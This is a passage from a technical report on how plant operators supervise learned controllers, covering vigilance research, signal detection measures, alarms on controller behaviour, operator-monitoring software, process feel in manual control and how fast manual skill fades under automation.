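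Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. That is too strong a summary of these numbers, because people kept detecting most of the signals. But those signals came about every two minutes. An operator whose learned controller goes wrong twice a year has far less to find, and the laboratory percentages may not hold at that rate.

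### Missing a fault, or not reporting it

An operator may fail to report a fault because it looked no different from normal running, or because it looked slightly odd but not odd enough to act on. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates the two by counting false alarms as well as successful detections, or hits. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

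where H is the share of real signals that the person reports and F is the share of non-signals that the person reports by mistake. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A second measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], gives the person's threshold for responding. It is 0 for someone with no leaning either way and rises as the person demands stronger evidence.

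As an invented example, suppose an operator starts a shift catching 84% of faults and raising a false alarm on 16% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. Later the operator catches only 69% of faults. The false alarms help show what has changed.

| Point in the shift | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
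| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Later, with attention elsewhere 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The last row shows why researchers have argued about this for 60 years. A person who looks away for part of the watch reports fewer real signals and fewer false ones. The formulas then give a slightly lower sensitivity and a somewhat stricter threshold, even though the person's actual sensitivity and threshold haven't changed.

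The experimental results conflict. Of two studies published in 1963, one found a stricter threshold and the other a loss of sensitivity. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard, whereas thresholds grew stricter in every kind of task he tested. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. In 2016 another group objected that modern tasks produce hardly any false alarms. When the false-alarm rate is already near zero, it can barely fall further, so a stricter threshold looks like lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* argues that some, but not all, of the measured losses are artefacts of this kind.

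Most process units change slowly, so when an operator misses something, a stricter threshold for reporting problems or a lapse of attention seems a more likely cause than lost sensitivity. A stricter threshold may even be sensible. *The vigilance decrement* discusses one explanation, that people start a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

Signal detection theory can show how much detection might fall as faults become rarer. Suppose an operator has a d′ of 2.0, regards a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, and uses the threshold that gives the fewest errors. The operator will catch 46% of faults if something is wrong on one check in ten, but fewer than 1% if something is wrong on one check in 1,000. The operator is equally alert and able to tell good control from bad in both cases, but at the lower rate nearly every suspicion would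 be a false alarm. If a missed fault is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator using the best threshold will catch 44% of faults even at the lower rate.

Operators learn from what happens to colleagues who stop a controller unnecessarily, even though they do not calculate thresholds. A company cannot make faults more common, but it can ensure that a false alarm has little consequence for the operator who raises it. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI were in effect reporting possible faults. A manager who responds impatiently to such calls will get fewer of them and may not hear about a real fault.

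### Too little work, or too much effort

Psychologists disagree about why attention declines. Some think too little happens to keep a person alert, so the mind wanders. Others think watching continuously for something rare is hard, stressful work that uses up a limited mental resource. The first explanation implies that a supervising operator needs more to do, and the second that the operator needs rest. Mackworth's half-hour break fits both explanations because it was both a change and a rest.

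Experiments with more demanding tasks have had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a study in which the performance of people monitoring three displays at once declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. Another group found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers all the results and that several causes often operate together.

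If both too little and too much work hurt performance, a graph of performance against workload should look like an upside-down U. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of process companies and their suppliers, set out to test this for board operators. Emerson (2021), which supplied the control system and simulation software, described the plan. James Henry of Lamar University in Texas would have students run a simulated debutaniser, a distillation column that separates butane from heavier hydrocarbons, and vary their workload from so little that they were bored to more than they could handle. He hoped to derive benchmarks that a plant could compare with its own records of operator actions. The inverted U was the study's hypothesis, so the announcement is not evidence for it. Even a clear result from students on one column would need checking before a company used it to set a minimum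 number of operator actions per hour.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple aircraft simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures than those with alternating reliability.

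The constant reliability levels included a low one, so the result suggests that constant reliability itself makes people check less, whether or not the automation is good. When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

Parasuraman and his co-authors called the effect complacency. Strictly, complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants. A missed failure does not prove this, because someone who divides attention sensibly between three tasks will still miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher would have to record how often people checked the automation and work out how often they should have.

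Assigning more units is the easiest way to keep a supervising operator busy, but the experiment is evidence against it. Honeywell's autonomous control room is meant to widen one person's responsibilities. That would prevent boredom, but it would also recreate the condition in which participants stopped noticing failures, with manual work in one place and steady automation in another. If a site sets a minimum workload, most of the work should therefore concern the process that the learned controller runs.

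### Alarms, colleagues and other work

A board operator's shift is very different from two hours of watching a blank dial. Operators talk to colleagues, take calls from the field and deal with other equipment, and Mackworth's own results suggest that such interruptions help. The signals also last longer in a control room, where a high tank level usually stays on the screen until somebody corrects it, than on the dial, where the pointer jumps and moves on. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when signals persist. These differences are good reasons not to apply the laboratory percentages to a control room, and *The vigilance decrement* acknowledges that much of the research has a degree of unreality.

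A persistent signal can still go unnoticed for a long time, and in a control room the delay before detection matters more than the percentage detected. Busy operators may also attend to the wrong thing. In the case Rezabek described, a fired heater switched to manual and nearly burned, and the crew missed it because they were occupied with a start-up.

Alarms solve a large part of the problem. Bainbridge thought that if people cannot watch for unlikely events, an automatic system with sound signals must do it. But she also asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working properly, since operators will not monitor it closely either after a long period without trouble. Alarms also cover only the faults that someone anticipated. In the fouled heater, a high-temperature alarm would never sound, and a low-temperature alarm would sound only after the valve had run out of travel.

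Field data could settle how well operators watch in practice, but there is little of it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, observe that plants store records of operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them. They examined data from a gas producer and found it difficult to extract anything useful about behaviour because of how the company had recorded it. Intervention records might show how long a deviation lasted before someone acted, but not whether operators had been looking or how many oddities they saw and chose to leave alone.

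Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where night crews switched the process to manual unless a manager was present. She saw this as evidence of how much people value their skill, though boredom may also have played a part. The anecdote comes from a single plant decades ago, but it suggests that some operators dislike passive supervision enough to give up the better controller.

The vigilance decrement is well established, and radar observers showed it on the job before anyone studied it in a laboratory. Its size among board operators with alarms and other duties is uncertain. A planner can reasonably assume that operators who watch continuously will not reliably catch a subtle fault, without assuming that they are useless after 30 minutes.

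### What a learned controller adds

Most of this applies to any reliable automation, including APC and a well-tuned PID loop. A learned controller is harder to watch mainly because strange behaviour no longer indicates that something is wrong. The valve moves that worried Yokkaichi's operators were apparently sound. After a few months, an operator correctly learns that odd moves usually work, and stops treating them as warnings. In signal detection terms, good and bad moves look alike, so the operator's sensitivity (d′) is low from the start of the shift. Rest and caffeine will not raise it, so the operator needs better information.

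Endsley argued in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI's opacity makes it harder for people to judge its limits and reliability. An operator can usually learn where a conventional loop struggles, such as when the valve sticks or the flow is very low. A learned controller's weak spots depend on its training data, and an operator can learn little about them from watching it perform well in familiar conditions.

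Retraining the controller can also make an operator's knowledge out of date. At Yokkaichi, a revised controller went into service a few weeks after the trial ended. An operator who has learned how one version responds to rain may mistake the next version's different response for a fault, or may overlook a real fault because they expect the new version to behave differently. No published experiment appears to have measured this effect on board operators, but a company can guard against it with little effort by telling crews what changed.

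### Giving the operator something better to watch

The most useful remedy is to have ordinary software watch the learned controller. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements in the process and "fail obviously". For a learned controller, that means alarms on its own behaviour as well as on temperatures and pressures. Engineers can set an alarm to sound when a valve is much further open than usual for the feed rate and weather, which would have exposed the fouled heater weeks earlier. Other checks can compare duplicate sensors or detect when a measurement leaves the range covered in training. All these checks should run separately from the controller so that one fault does not disable both.

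*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an advisory system for a simulated formaldehyde plant that checked one model's output against another's. A reinforcement-learning program calculated an exact control value, and a separate probabilistic model, based on expert knowledge and physical equations, calculated an acceptable range. If the exact value fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range. In a closed-loop version, the same disagreement could trigger an alarm or disconnect the controller.

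The drawback is more alarms. If most of them are false, operators will learn to disregard them, for the same reason that they disregard odd valve moves. Before connecting the new alarms to the board, a site should therefore test them on several months of past data and count how often they would have sounded.

A display of the controller's intended next moves would help differently, by giving the operator a prediction to compare with events. If the display shows that the tower level should rise by 2% in ten minutes and it falls instead, something is wrong with the process, a sensor or the controller's model. APC already calculates a sequence of future moves, but many reinforcement-learning controllers produce only the next one, so engineers would have to run the controller forward on a simulator to obtain a forecast.

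Bainbridge argued that if an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Few companies will accept that for a controller they bought to save steam. She also doubted that people would watch a special display for a rare failure. Both points favour using the forecast to trigger an alarm when the outcome diverges from it, and using the display to help the operator investigate.

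Scheduled checks can return the operator's attention to the process if they require some thought. Traditionally, operators write readings in a log, but Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In a better check, the operator would predict every hour or two which way the controller will move a valve next, and then see the answer. This would provide the feedback that helped Mackworth's participants, and a supervisor could infer from a run of wrong predictions that either the operator no longer understands how the unit is running or the controller has changed its behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested this with a learned controller, and if the checks came too often, operators would soon answer them without thinking.

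Bainbridge advised against planting artificial faults in the live system to give operators something to find, because they would stop trusting it. Planting faults is safer in training. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several experiments in which people who first practised with frequent signals did better on later watches, even when signals had become rare. Simulator sessions with many subtle controller faults may therefore make operators more ready to report such faults at the board, though the experiments used simple detection tasks and do not show how long the benefit would last.

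### Software that watches the operator

A more ambitious remedy is to monitor the operator as well as the plant. The most relevant experiments used the formaldehyde simulator. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and divided them into four groups. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all this plus the AI advice. Everyone handled three faults, the last of which was a temperature-control failure that set off a flood of alarms.

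*Managing the unexpected* analyses 87 of the participants. In the two simpler faults, both affecting the pressure in a methanol tank, people with AI advice reacted sooner, recovered sooner and set off fewer alarms than those with on-screen procedures alone. In the alarm flood, the advice made little difference. People who had it acknowledged more alarms, but their error rate was not significantly lower. Ranking the alarms by priority, a much simpler measure, did reduce the error rate in the flood. That finding needs replicating, since it was one of 31 comparisons between the same two groups, of which one or two would be expected to be significant by chance.

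Abbas and colleagues compared the last two groups, 47 people in all, using questionnaires, eye trackers, smartwatches and the simulator's records. Those with AI advice acted faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload, but scored lower on questionnaires about situation awareness. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists better situation awareness among the benefits. Within the AI group, people who acknowledged the advice more often scored higher on one of the awareness questionnaires, so the advice does not seem to have reduced everyone's awareness equally. The severity of the plant's final state was nearly the same with and without AI.

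The team then trained a program to predict when a participant was going to fail. It used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen condition from a sequence of observations. The observations were process readings, alarms and the participant's actions, such as opening a procedure or switching a valve to manual. The model sorted each second of a run into one of three conditions. One condition appeared only in the runs of people who eventually failed, often well before the failure. Abbas and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.8% in the alarm flood.

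That is impressive for software that needs no headset or wristband. Amazu and colleagues favour ordinary plant records because operators may find eye trackers and electrode caps intrusive in daily work. But if the figure is a share of people, the model misjudged about two of the 47. All 47 faced the same fault on the same simulator, and experienced operators on a real unit may behave quite differently before they get into trouble.

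A further difficulty is that an operator on an ordinary shift is rarely about to fail, whereas many participants failed in the alarm flood. If one assessment in 1,000 concerned an operator heading for failure, and the software kept its 95.8% accuracy for both these operators and the others, it would issue about 44 false alerts for every correct one. The shift supervisor who received them would face the same problem as the operator watching the controller, and would probably respond in the same way.

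The experiments also tested how people handle a fault that is already apparent, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. But supervising a learned controller consists mainly of long periods in which nothing happens, when attentive and distracted operators alike leave few actions in the plant's records. For now, this kind of software is better suited to simulator training, where an instructor can see whether its warnings are right, than to deciding whether an operator on a quiet night shift is still paying attention.

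## What process feel consists of

An operator who notices a failing controller in time still has to steady the unit by hand. That takes process feel, the practised sense of how far, how fast and after what delay a process responds to a control change. People who have it often cannot explain it. In Bainbridge's *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974), people who thought aloud while running a simulated steelworks stated the size of a control change but rarely gave a reason for it. A trainer can still split the skill into parts and check each one separately, as the table shows for an invented steam-heated distillation column.

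| Part of the skill | What the operator knows | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, the size of the response to a move | An extra tonne of steam an hour (1 t/h) eventually raises the temperature by 2 °C | The temperature settles at the wrong value |
| Delay and speed | Nothing shows for 10 minutes, and the change then takes about an hour to finish | The operator corrects again before the last move has worked |
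| Interactions | More steam also raises the pressure and lowers the liquid level at the bottom | Curing one deviation causes another |
| Live constraints | On a hot afternoon the condenser has little capacity to spare | A move of the right size runs into a limit |
| Current trend | The temperature was already climbing before the move | The operator adds a full correction to a change that is under way |

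Control engineers measure the first two parts with a step test. In the University of Edinburgh exercise *Open Loop Tuning*, students change one input and use a graph of the response to find the size of the change, the dead time and the time constant, which describes how quickly the response develops once it begins. An operator with good process feel roughly knows those numbers for many valves.

Operators' gains, meaning how strongly they respond to an error, can also be measured. In *The Influence of Display type on Decision Making* (1971), Bainbridge plotted the size of each control action by an experienced steelworks manager against the error he was correcting. Operators differed in both their gain and the size of error they tolerated. A plant could draw the same graph from its DCS records.

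### Raising a column by four degrees

Suppose the column is steady and has to run 4 °C hotter, with the temperature loop in manual. The gain is 2 °C per t/h, the dead time is 10 minutes and the time constant is 20 minutes, so once the temperature starts to move it covers 63% of the distance in 20 minutes. If the operator adds Δu t/h of steam, the rise after t minutes is

ΔT = 2 × Δu × [1 − e^(−(t − 10)/20)]

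for t greater than 10, and zero before that. The effects of several moves add together.

A skilled operator divides the error of 4 by the gain of 2, adds 2 t/h and waits for the process to respond. An unpractised operator knows the gain equally well, but checks the screen every ten minutes and each time corrects for all the error still showing.

| Minute | Skilled operator: rise (°C) | Unpractised operator: rise (°C) | Unpractised operator: change in steam (t/h) | Unpractised operator: total steam added (t/h) |
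|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | +2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.6 | +1.2 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 4.1 | about 0 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 6.6 | −1.3 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 8.1 | −2.0 | 1.8 |

At minute 10 the temperature has not moved, so the unpractised operator adds another 2 t/h. At minute 20 it has risen by 1.6 °C, all of it from the first move. The remaining error is 2.4 °C, which calls for another 1.2 t/h. The total is now 5.2 t/h, enough to heat the column by more than 10 °C. By minute 40 the three moves have together produced

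(4 × 0.78) + (4 × 0.63) + (2.4 × 0.39) = 6.6 °C,

and by minute 50 the rise is 8.1 °C, twice what the operator wanted, although steam has been coming off since minute 40.

At minute 30 the unpractised operator's column is on target, while the skilled operator's is still 1.5 °C short. A supervisor who looked only at that moment would probably mistake the unpractised operator for the better one.

With these numbers, an operator who follows the ten-minute rule never gets the column under control. The temperature keeps swinging between roughly its starting value and 8 °C above it, completing a cycle about every 100 minutes. If the operator waited 30 minutes between corrections, the temperature would overshoot by about 1 °C and then settle.

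A mistake about gain is easier to correct. A patient operator who believed that 1 t/h of steam raised the temperature by only 1 °C would add 4 t/h. At minute 20 the screen would show a rise of 3.1 °C where the operator expected 1.6 °C, which leaves plenty of time to remove half the added steam. A test of manual skill should therefore measure the time between an operator's moves as well as their size.

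### Few moves, then a wait

Bainbridge drew the same contrast in *Ironies of Automation*. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with as few control actions as possible, while inexperienced operators make it oscillate around the target. Her source was *The Human Operator in Process Control*, a 1974 collection of studies edited by Edwards and Lees.

*The interaction between human and automatic control* (Attwood, 1969), a study in that collection, describes how this happened on a real plant, where a paper machine's crew had to reduce the weight of the paper from 22.9 to 21.3 pounds. The operator closed the pulp valve at 22:05, just after the shift change. A sample at 22:20 weighed 22.6 pounds, so he closed it further. The sample at 22:50 was exactly right, but the next was too light, at 20.2 pounds, so he opened the valve. The one after that was too heavy.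 The weight swung up and down until 04:00, and the valve ended up where he had first set it.

The operator had judged the gain perfectly. But Attwood gives this process a typical dead time of 3 minutes and a time constant of 20 minutes. With those lags, a sample taken 15 minutes after a move shows less than half of the move's effect.

The case also complicates Bainbridge's contrast, because this operator was experienced. Attwood remarked that machine operators had made such changes hundreds if not thousands of times. All those he interviewed knew about the delay, but they all thought the weight jumped to its new value after a wait, when in fact it changes gradually. They got only one sample about every half-hour, so they had never seen the gradual change. Years at the board do not guarantee good timing, so a company should test its veteran operators before treating their skill as the standard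 that automation might erode.

Attwood then built a laboratory version from a kettle, 18 feet of copper pipe and a tank, and asked laboratory staff to raise the water temperature, for example from 40 °C to 55 °C. People who could adjust the heat at any time made too many changes, made them too large, and easily caused the temperature to oscillate. A new group, allowed one adjustment every five minutes, mostly brought it under control on the first attempt. Another group, who saw a recorder chart of the temperature instead of a thermometer, did much better still. By later trials, many of them moved the control straight to the right setting and waited.

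Attwood showed typical traces but gave no statistics, and each condition had different people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some improvement is plausible, since a forced pause and a visible curve both help with timing. The participants were new to the task, unlike an operator whose unit has run under a learned controller for years.

However, the evidence on charts is mixed. *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems* (Umbers, 1976) reviews an experiment on a distillation column in which losing the chart recorders mattered less than expected, though they were useful for moving to a new operating point. In another experiment, a recorder made practically no difference. Charts probably help most with changes like the one in the steam example, and less with small corrections around a steady state.

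Control-room consultant Nimmo (2008) argues in *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer* that operators learned to recognise patterns in many trends at once by using the old instrument panels with their pen charts. He says early DCS software displayed trends badly, operators used them less, and their work became more reactive. His historical account includes no measurements, but it suggests that companies weakened one part of process feel before learned controllers arrived.

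Bainbridge's claim about disuse is less well supported than her comparison of novices and experts. She wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, "particularly the refinements of gain and timing", so that a former expert who has been monitoring may now be an inexperienced operator. She cited no study for this. The word "physical" is also odd, because she called the movements in process control trivial in her 1974 paper. The operator of the steam valve only has to type a number. The memory of sizes and delays could fade, as could the confidence to wait, and these may fade at a different rate from a pilot's hand movements. A rusty expert who has forgotten how long a delay lasts may still remember that there is one, which would make them more patient than a novice.

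### A plant fault or a mistimed move

Poor timing also makes faults harder to diagnose. At minute 30 in the steam example, the unpractised operator sees the temperature on target and leaves the steam almost unchanged. Ten minutes later the column is 2.5 °C hotter. A drop in feed rate or a steam valve stuck too far open could cause the same rise. The cause here is the steam added at minutes 10 and 20, but to know that, the operator would have to recall each move and work out how much of its effect was still to come.

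The skilled operator has made one move and expects a rise of 3.1 °C at minute 40. If the screen shows 6.6 °C instead, something other than the move caused the extra 3.5 °C, and the operator has reason to look for a fault. Operators can make this check only if they can predict the rise.

Bainbridge observed that operators who have lost their manual skill have to wait for feedback, and then cannot easily tell whether it shows a fault in the system or their own misjudgement. Undoing their earlier moves also adds to their work. The confusion is likely to be worse after a learned controller is shed, because something probably is wrong with the plant. An operator then has good reason to blame the equipment for a swing that their own moves are causing, and every extra correction makes the trend harder for anyone else to read.

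### The picture in the operator's head

Knowing how the column responds is of limited use to an operator who doesn't know what it is doing now. Bainbridge called this current knowledge "working storage". It consists of predictions and decisions that the operator has already made and expects to need, rather than raw readings. It takes time to build, and she reported that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after a controller is shed lacks most of this knowledge.

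Bainbridge's steelworks study shows what an operator's mental picture of the process contains. One person shared out electricity among five furnaces, under a limit on the total used in each half-hour. While power use was acceptable, the operator reviewed each furnace in turn, noting its current stage, what it would do next and how that would change the total. If the coming change would cause trouble, the operator chose a response in advance, so part of the thinking was already done when the total later went out of limits. An operator who saw that a furnace was about to finish a power-heavy stage might leave the power alone.

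Beginners reacted to each error as it appeared and learned only slowly to allow for future events. They also checked the furnaces in alphabetical order, while experienced operators grouped those at the same stage. Yet experienced operators and university students differed little on measures of what they did at the controls. The difference appeared mainly in what they said while thinking aloud, so an assessor who looks only at their control moves during a quiet period may miss it.

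An operator's mental picture of the process can also go out of date. An operator might plan to cut power when one furnace changed stage, fail to notice that another furnace had since made the cut unnecessary, and cut power anyway. Power use in this task responded immediately to the controls, so the study gives no evidence about dead time. But the operators built their picture by repeatedly deciding what to do next, which someone supervising a learned controller rarely has to do.

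### When one move affects the whole unit

The steam example has one valve and one temperature. In *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, a book chapter on control-room work, Kluge (2014) identifies features that make a real plant harder to control, drawing on earlier research and her group's interviews in process industries. Three of these features bear directly on manual skill.

The variables are coupled, so an operator cannot change one without disturbing others. Extra steam for the column may leave less for a neighbouring unit, whose operator then makes a correction that disturbs the column. Kluge notes that poor coordination between operators of linked units can contribute to shutdowns.

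The plant also changes when nobody touches it. Hot weather warms the equipment and natural raw materials vary in quality, so gains drift. A gain of 2 °C per t/h in March may no longer hold in July. Operators therefore need practice in different conditions as well as many repetitions, which favours people who have worked a board through several seasons.

Operators also see only a limited selection of measurements on screens and cannot watch the reaction or the boiling. When a loop runs in automatic, an operator can adjust its setpoint for years and learn very little about the valve it moves. If the loop then drops to manual, the operator needs to know the valve's gain, which they may never have used.

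Kluge adds that operators have to balance conflicting goals, such as output and safety, and coordinate with the rest of the crew. Her list of their tasks includes walking through the unit to maintain a "process feel" by observing the equipment directly. This kind of feel is broader than the control skill in the steam example, but the two support each other. An operator who has seen the length of pipe between the steam valve and the column has a reason to remember the dead time.

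### Conditions that nobody has run by hand

Even an operator who keeps all this knowledge fresh may find that it no longer matches how the plant runs. Kern, in *Advanced process control*, explains that people running a unit by hand tend to stay well away from its constraints and make fewer adjustments, which loses some capacity or yield, or uses more energy. Automatic multivariable control is profitable because it pushes the unit towards a constraint, backs off when the constraint tightens and follows it when it recedes. Kern writes about conventional APC and sells a simpler alternative to its usual form, but his description of manual operation is hardly controversial. Rewarding a learned controller for saving steam or raising output also favours running close to the constraints.

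The normal operating point therefore moves, and the gains may change with it. In a distillation column close to flooding, when rising vapour starts to carry liquid upwards, extra steam can make the separation worse. An operator whose experience comes from the middle of the range would add steam expecting the separation to improve, and it would get worse. The crews at Yokkaichi know their tower well, but now that a controller runs it on much less steam, it may seldom have the heat balance they learned.

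Operators also have less room for error. Suppose an interlock trips the column at 3 °C above its new target. In the steam example, the skilled operator stays well below that limit, but the unpractised one trips the unit before minute 45. When people ran the column by hand with a 10 °C margin, the same clumsy correction would only have spoiled some product.

Watching the controller teaches operators something about the new conditions, but perhaps only about the path the controller takes. Umbers describes an experiment by Brigham and Laios in which people studied the records of an automatic controller before running the process themselves. They did almost as well as the best-instructed group until they strayed from the controller's path. Then they did worse, apparently because they had no adequate model of the plant outside that narrow range. The experiment used a laboratory apparatus and a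 simple controller, but the problem should be at least as serious with a learned controller, since a shed is likely to leave the plant off its usual path.

Operators may also copy habits that suit only an automatic controller. In the discussion of Attwood's paper, an engineer named Bridge recalled a paper-machine operator who used to change the weight with very few valve moves. After seeing a computer work the valve, the operator made more and larger moves on the few occasions when he had control. This is only one recollection about one man, but a controller can make frequent moves because it keeps track of them all. An operator who moves the valve as often without keeping track ends up in the same position as the unpractised operator at minute 30.

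A site can measure how far its operating point has moved by comparing a year of closed-loop data with data from the last year of manual operation. If a combination of feed rate, temperature and steam flow appears only in the closed-loop data, even the site's most experienced operators have never handled it manually.

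## How fast manual-control skill fades

Operators who once ran a unit well by hand can lose the ability after a controller takes over. Researchers can measure this skill fade by training people, stopping their practice and testing them again after different intervals. Only one experiment appears to have done this with APC running a process unit, and its results became public through a podcast.

### Half the accuracy in two weeks

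The Center for Operator Performance commissioned the experiment from James Henry at Lamar University, who was also studying operators' workload for the center. Henry received $83,623 for the work, according to Lamar University's *Dr. James Henry awarded $141K for industry research* (2020). He planned to test student volunteers on a simulator and hoped to check the results against alarm and operator-action records from real plants.

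David Strobhar, who founded the center, described the findings in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). Engineering students spent about three weeks learning to run a simulated debutaniser on a DCS, until they reached a level they could sustain. Henry then split them into groups that ran the column with APC on for different lengths of time. After one week with APC, students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from 60% to about 30%, and it was still about 30% for students who used APC for as long as six weeks.

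Henry does not seem to have published a written report, so Strobhar's spoken account is the only source for these figures. It leaves out the number of students, the definition of accuracy, the spread of the scores and any statistical test. Strobhar also doesn't say whether Henry ever obtained the plant records.

If the students lost a tenth of their starting score in the first week, they fell from 60% to 54%, then to 30% a week later, and no lower after that. This pattern is odd because people usually forget fastest at the beginning. Losing 10% of the remaining score each week would have left the students at 49% after two weeks and 32% after six, so the end point is plausible. The sudden drop in the second week is harder to explain, though a few poor scores in a small group could have produced it.

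Strobhar concluded from the level stretch that the loss stops after two weeks, but did not report what students would have scored before any training, so we can't tell how much skill they kept. If a beginner with some engineering knowledge gets 30% right, the scores levelled off because the students had lost everything they learned, whereas if a beginner gets almost nothing right, they kept half of it.

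He also mentioned no group that stayed away from the simulator, so the results cannot show whether watching APC run the column preserved some of the students' knowledge. Board operators watch the unit for a whole shift, which could help them a little in retaining what they know.

The controller was conventional APC rather than a learned controller, but this limits the result only slightly, because operators lose manual practice with either. The students' short training limits it much more. At their best they got 60% right, and a company would not put an operator with that record in charge of a debutaniser.

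### New skill and old skill

How well people first learn a task best predicts how much of it they retain, according to a 1972 review that Gawron (2019) cites with approval. Her own review, *The Doing*, written at the US research organisation MITRE, covers several decades of experiments. In one, people learned to fly simulated space missions and returned up to 120 days later. Those who had done 60 training runs lost twice as much skill as those who had done 120. In another, 200 soldiers' scores on a test of basic skills fell by an average of 18–26% in the six weeks after basic training. Henry's students lost about twice that share in two weeks.

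Experienced people can keep much more of their skill. Gawron describes a 1973 study in which 15 naval aviators made simulated carrier landings. Some were flying regularly, and others had not flown for one or two years. Those who had been away for a year did slightly worse than those in practice, and a second year away made no further difference. This plateau resembles the one at Lamar, but it followed a much smaller loss. With only 15 aviators, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline in the second year.

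An operator at Yokkaichi who had adjusted the same two valves thousands of times probably has more in common with the aviators than with the students. But a long career may not be enough to preserve the skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. That study was observational, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both do more of it and be better at it. Even so, it gives a site little reason to exempt its veterans from practice.

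Strobhar expects working operators to score higher than Henry's students but to show a similar pattern of loss, because he has seen this in other research with students and operators. *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023) supports part of this with a direct comparison between 16 nuclear engineering students and professional operators from an earlier experiment. The students ran a simplified reactor simulator in four sessions, about two weeks apart.

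On the simple simulator, the students made errors on 2.4% of tasks in their first session and 0.7% in their fourth, close to the operators' 0.6%. They were still slower, taking 6.5 seconds per task compared with the operators' 4.8. They also rated their own situation awareness much higher than the operators rated theirs, which Yang and colleagues suspect was overconfidence. The experiment did not test how much skill either group would retain after a long break.

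The comparison with the Lamar figures is awkward because the students went two weeks without practice three times and did better after each gap. They were still learning, which would hide some forgetting. They also had written procedures to follow, whereas an operator who takes over a column may have no procedure that says how much steam to add. Performance should decline less over a long absence when operators can look up the steps than when they must rely on memory.

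### What fades first

The standard reference on skill fade is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, who combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people scored on average 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of freshly trained people would outscore the average person after such a gap. According to Gan and Gan's summary, the meta-analysis also found that people lose cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones.

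The average combines very different tasks, and much of the retention research that Gawron reviews used students or recruits who had only just learned the tasks they were tested on. How the loss differs between kinds of task is probably more useful to a planner than the average loss.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference among working airline pilots. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about. Even pilots who said they seldom practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds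 wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Casner and his colleagues had no scores from before the pilots relied on automation, so they could not measure how fast the pilots' skills faded. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. The finding about wandering minds does suggest that a person who supervises actively may keep more of the skill.

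Board operators' manual-control skill may be less durable than pilots'. Pilots best retain the hand movements of flying, and operators' work has almost no equivalent. An operator's skill lies mostly in remembering and predicting how the unit behaves, which is closer to the tasks on which Casner's pilots struggled.

Gawron's review describes a 1972 experiment on flying a space vehicle from launch to orbit. People's continuous control held up fairly well for three months and was at its worst by about four. Their performance of procedures deteriorated badly after one month and dropped sharply again at four. An earlier experiment on instrument flying also found that people forgot more of the procedures than of the flying itself over four months.

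One industrial task in the review is an exception. In 1978, paid trainees learned to operate a conveyor painting process with 83 ordered steps and 24 numerical settings, and a 70-day gap had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps the steps followed each other so logically that trainees could recall each one from the one before. The result is evidence against treating one month as a general limit on how long people can remember a procedure.

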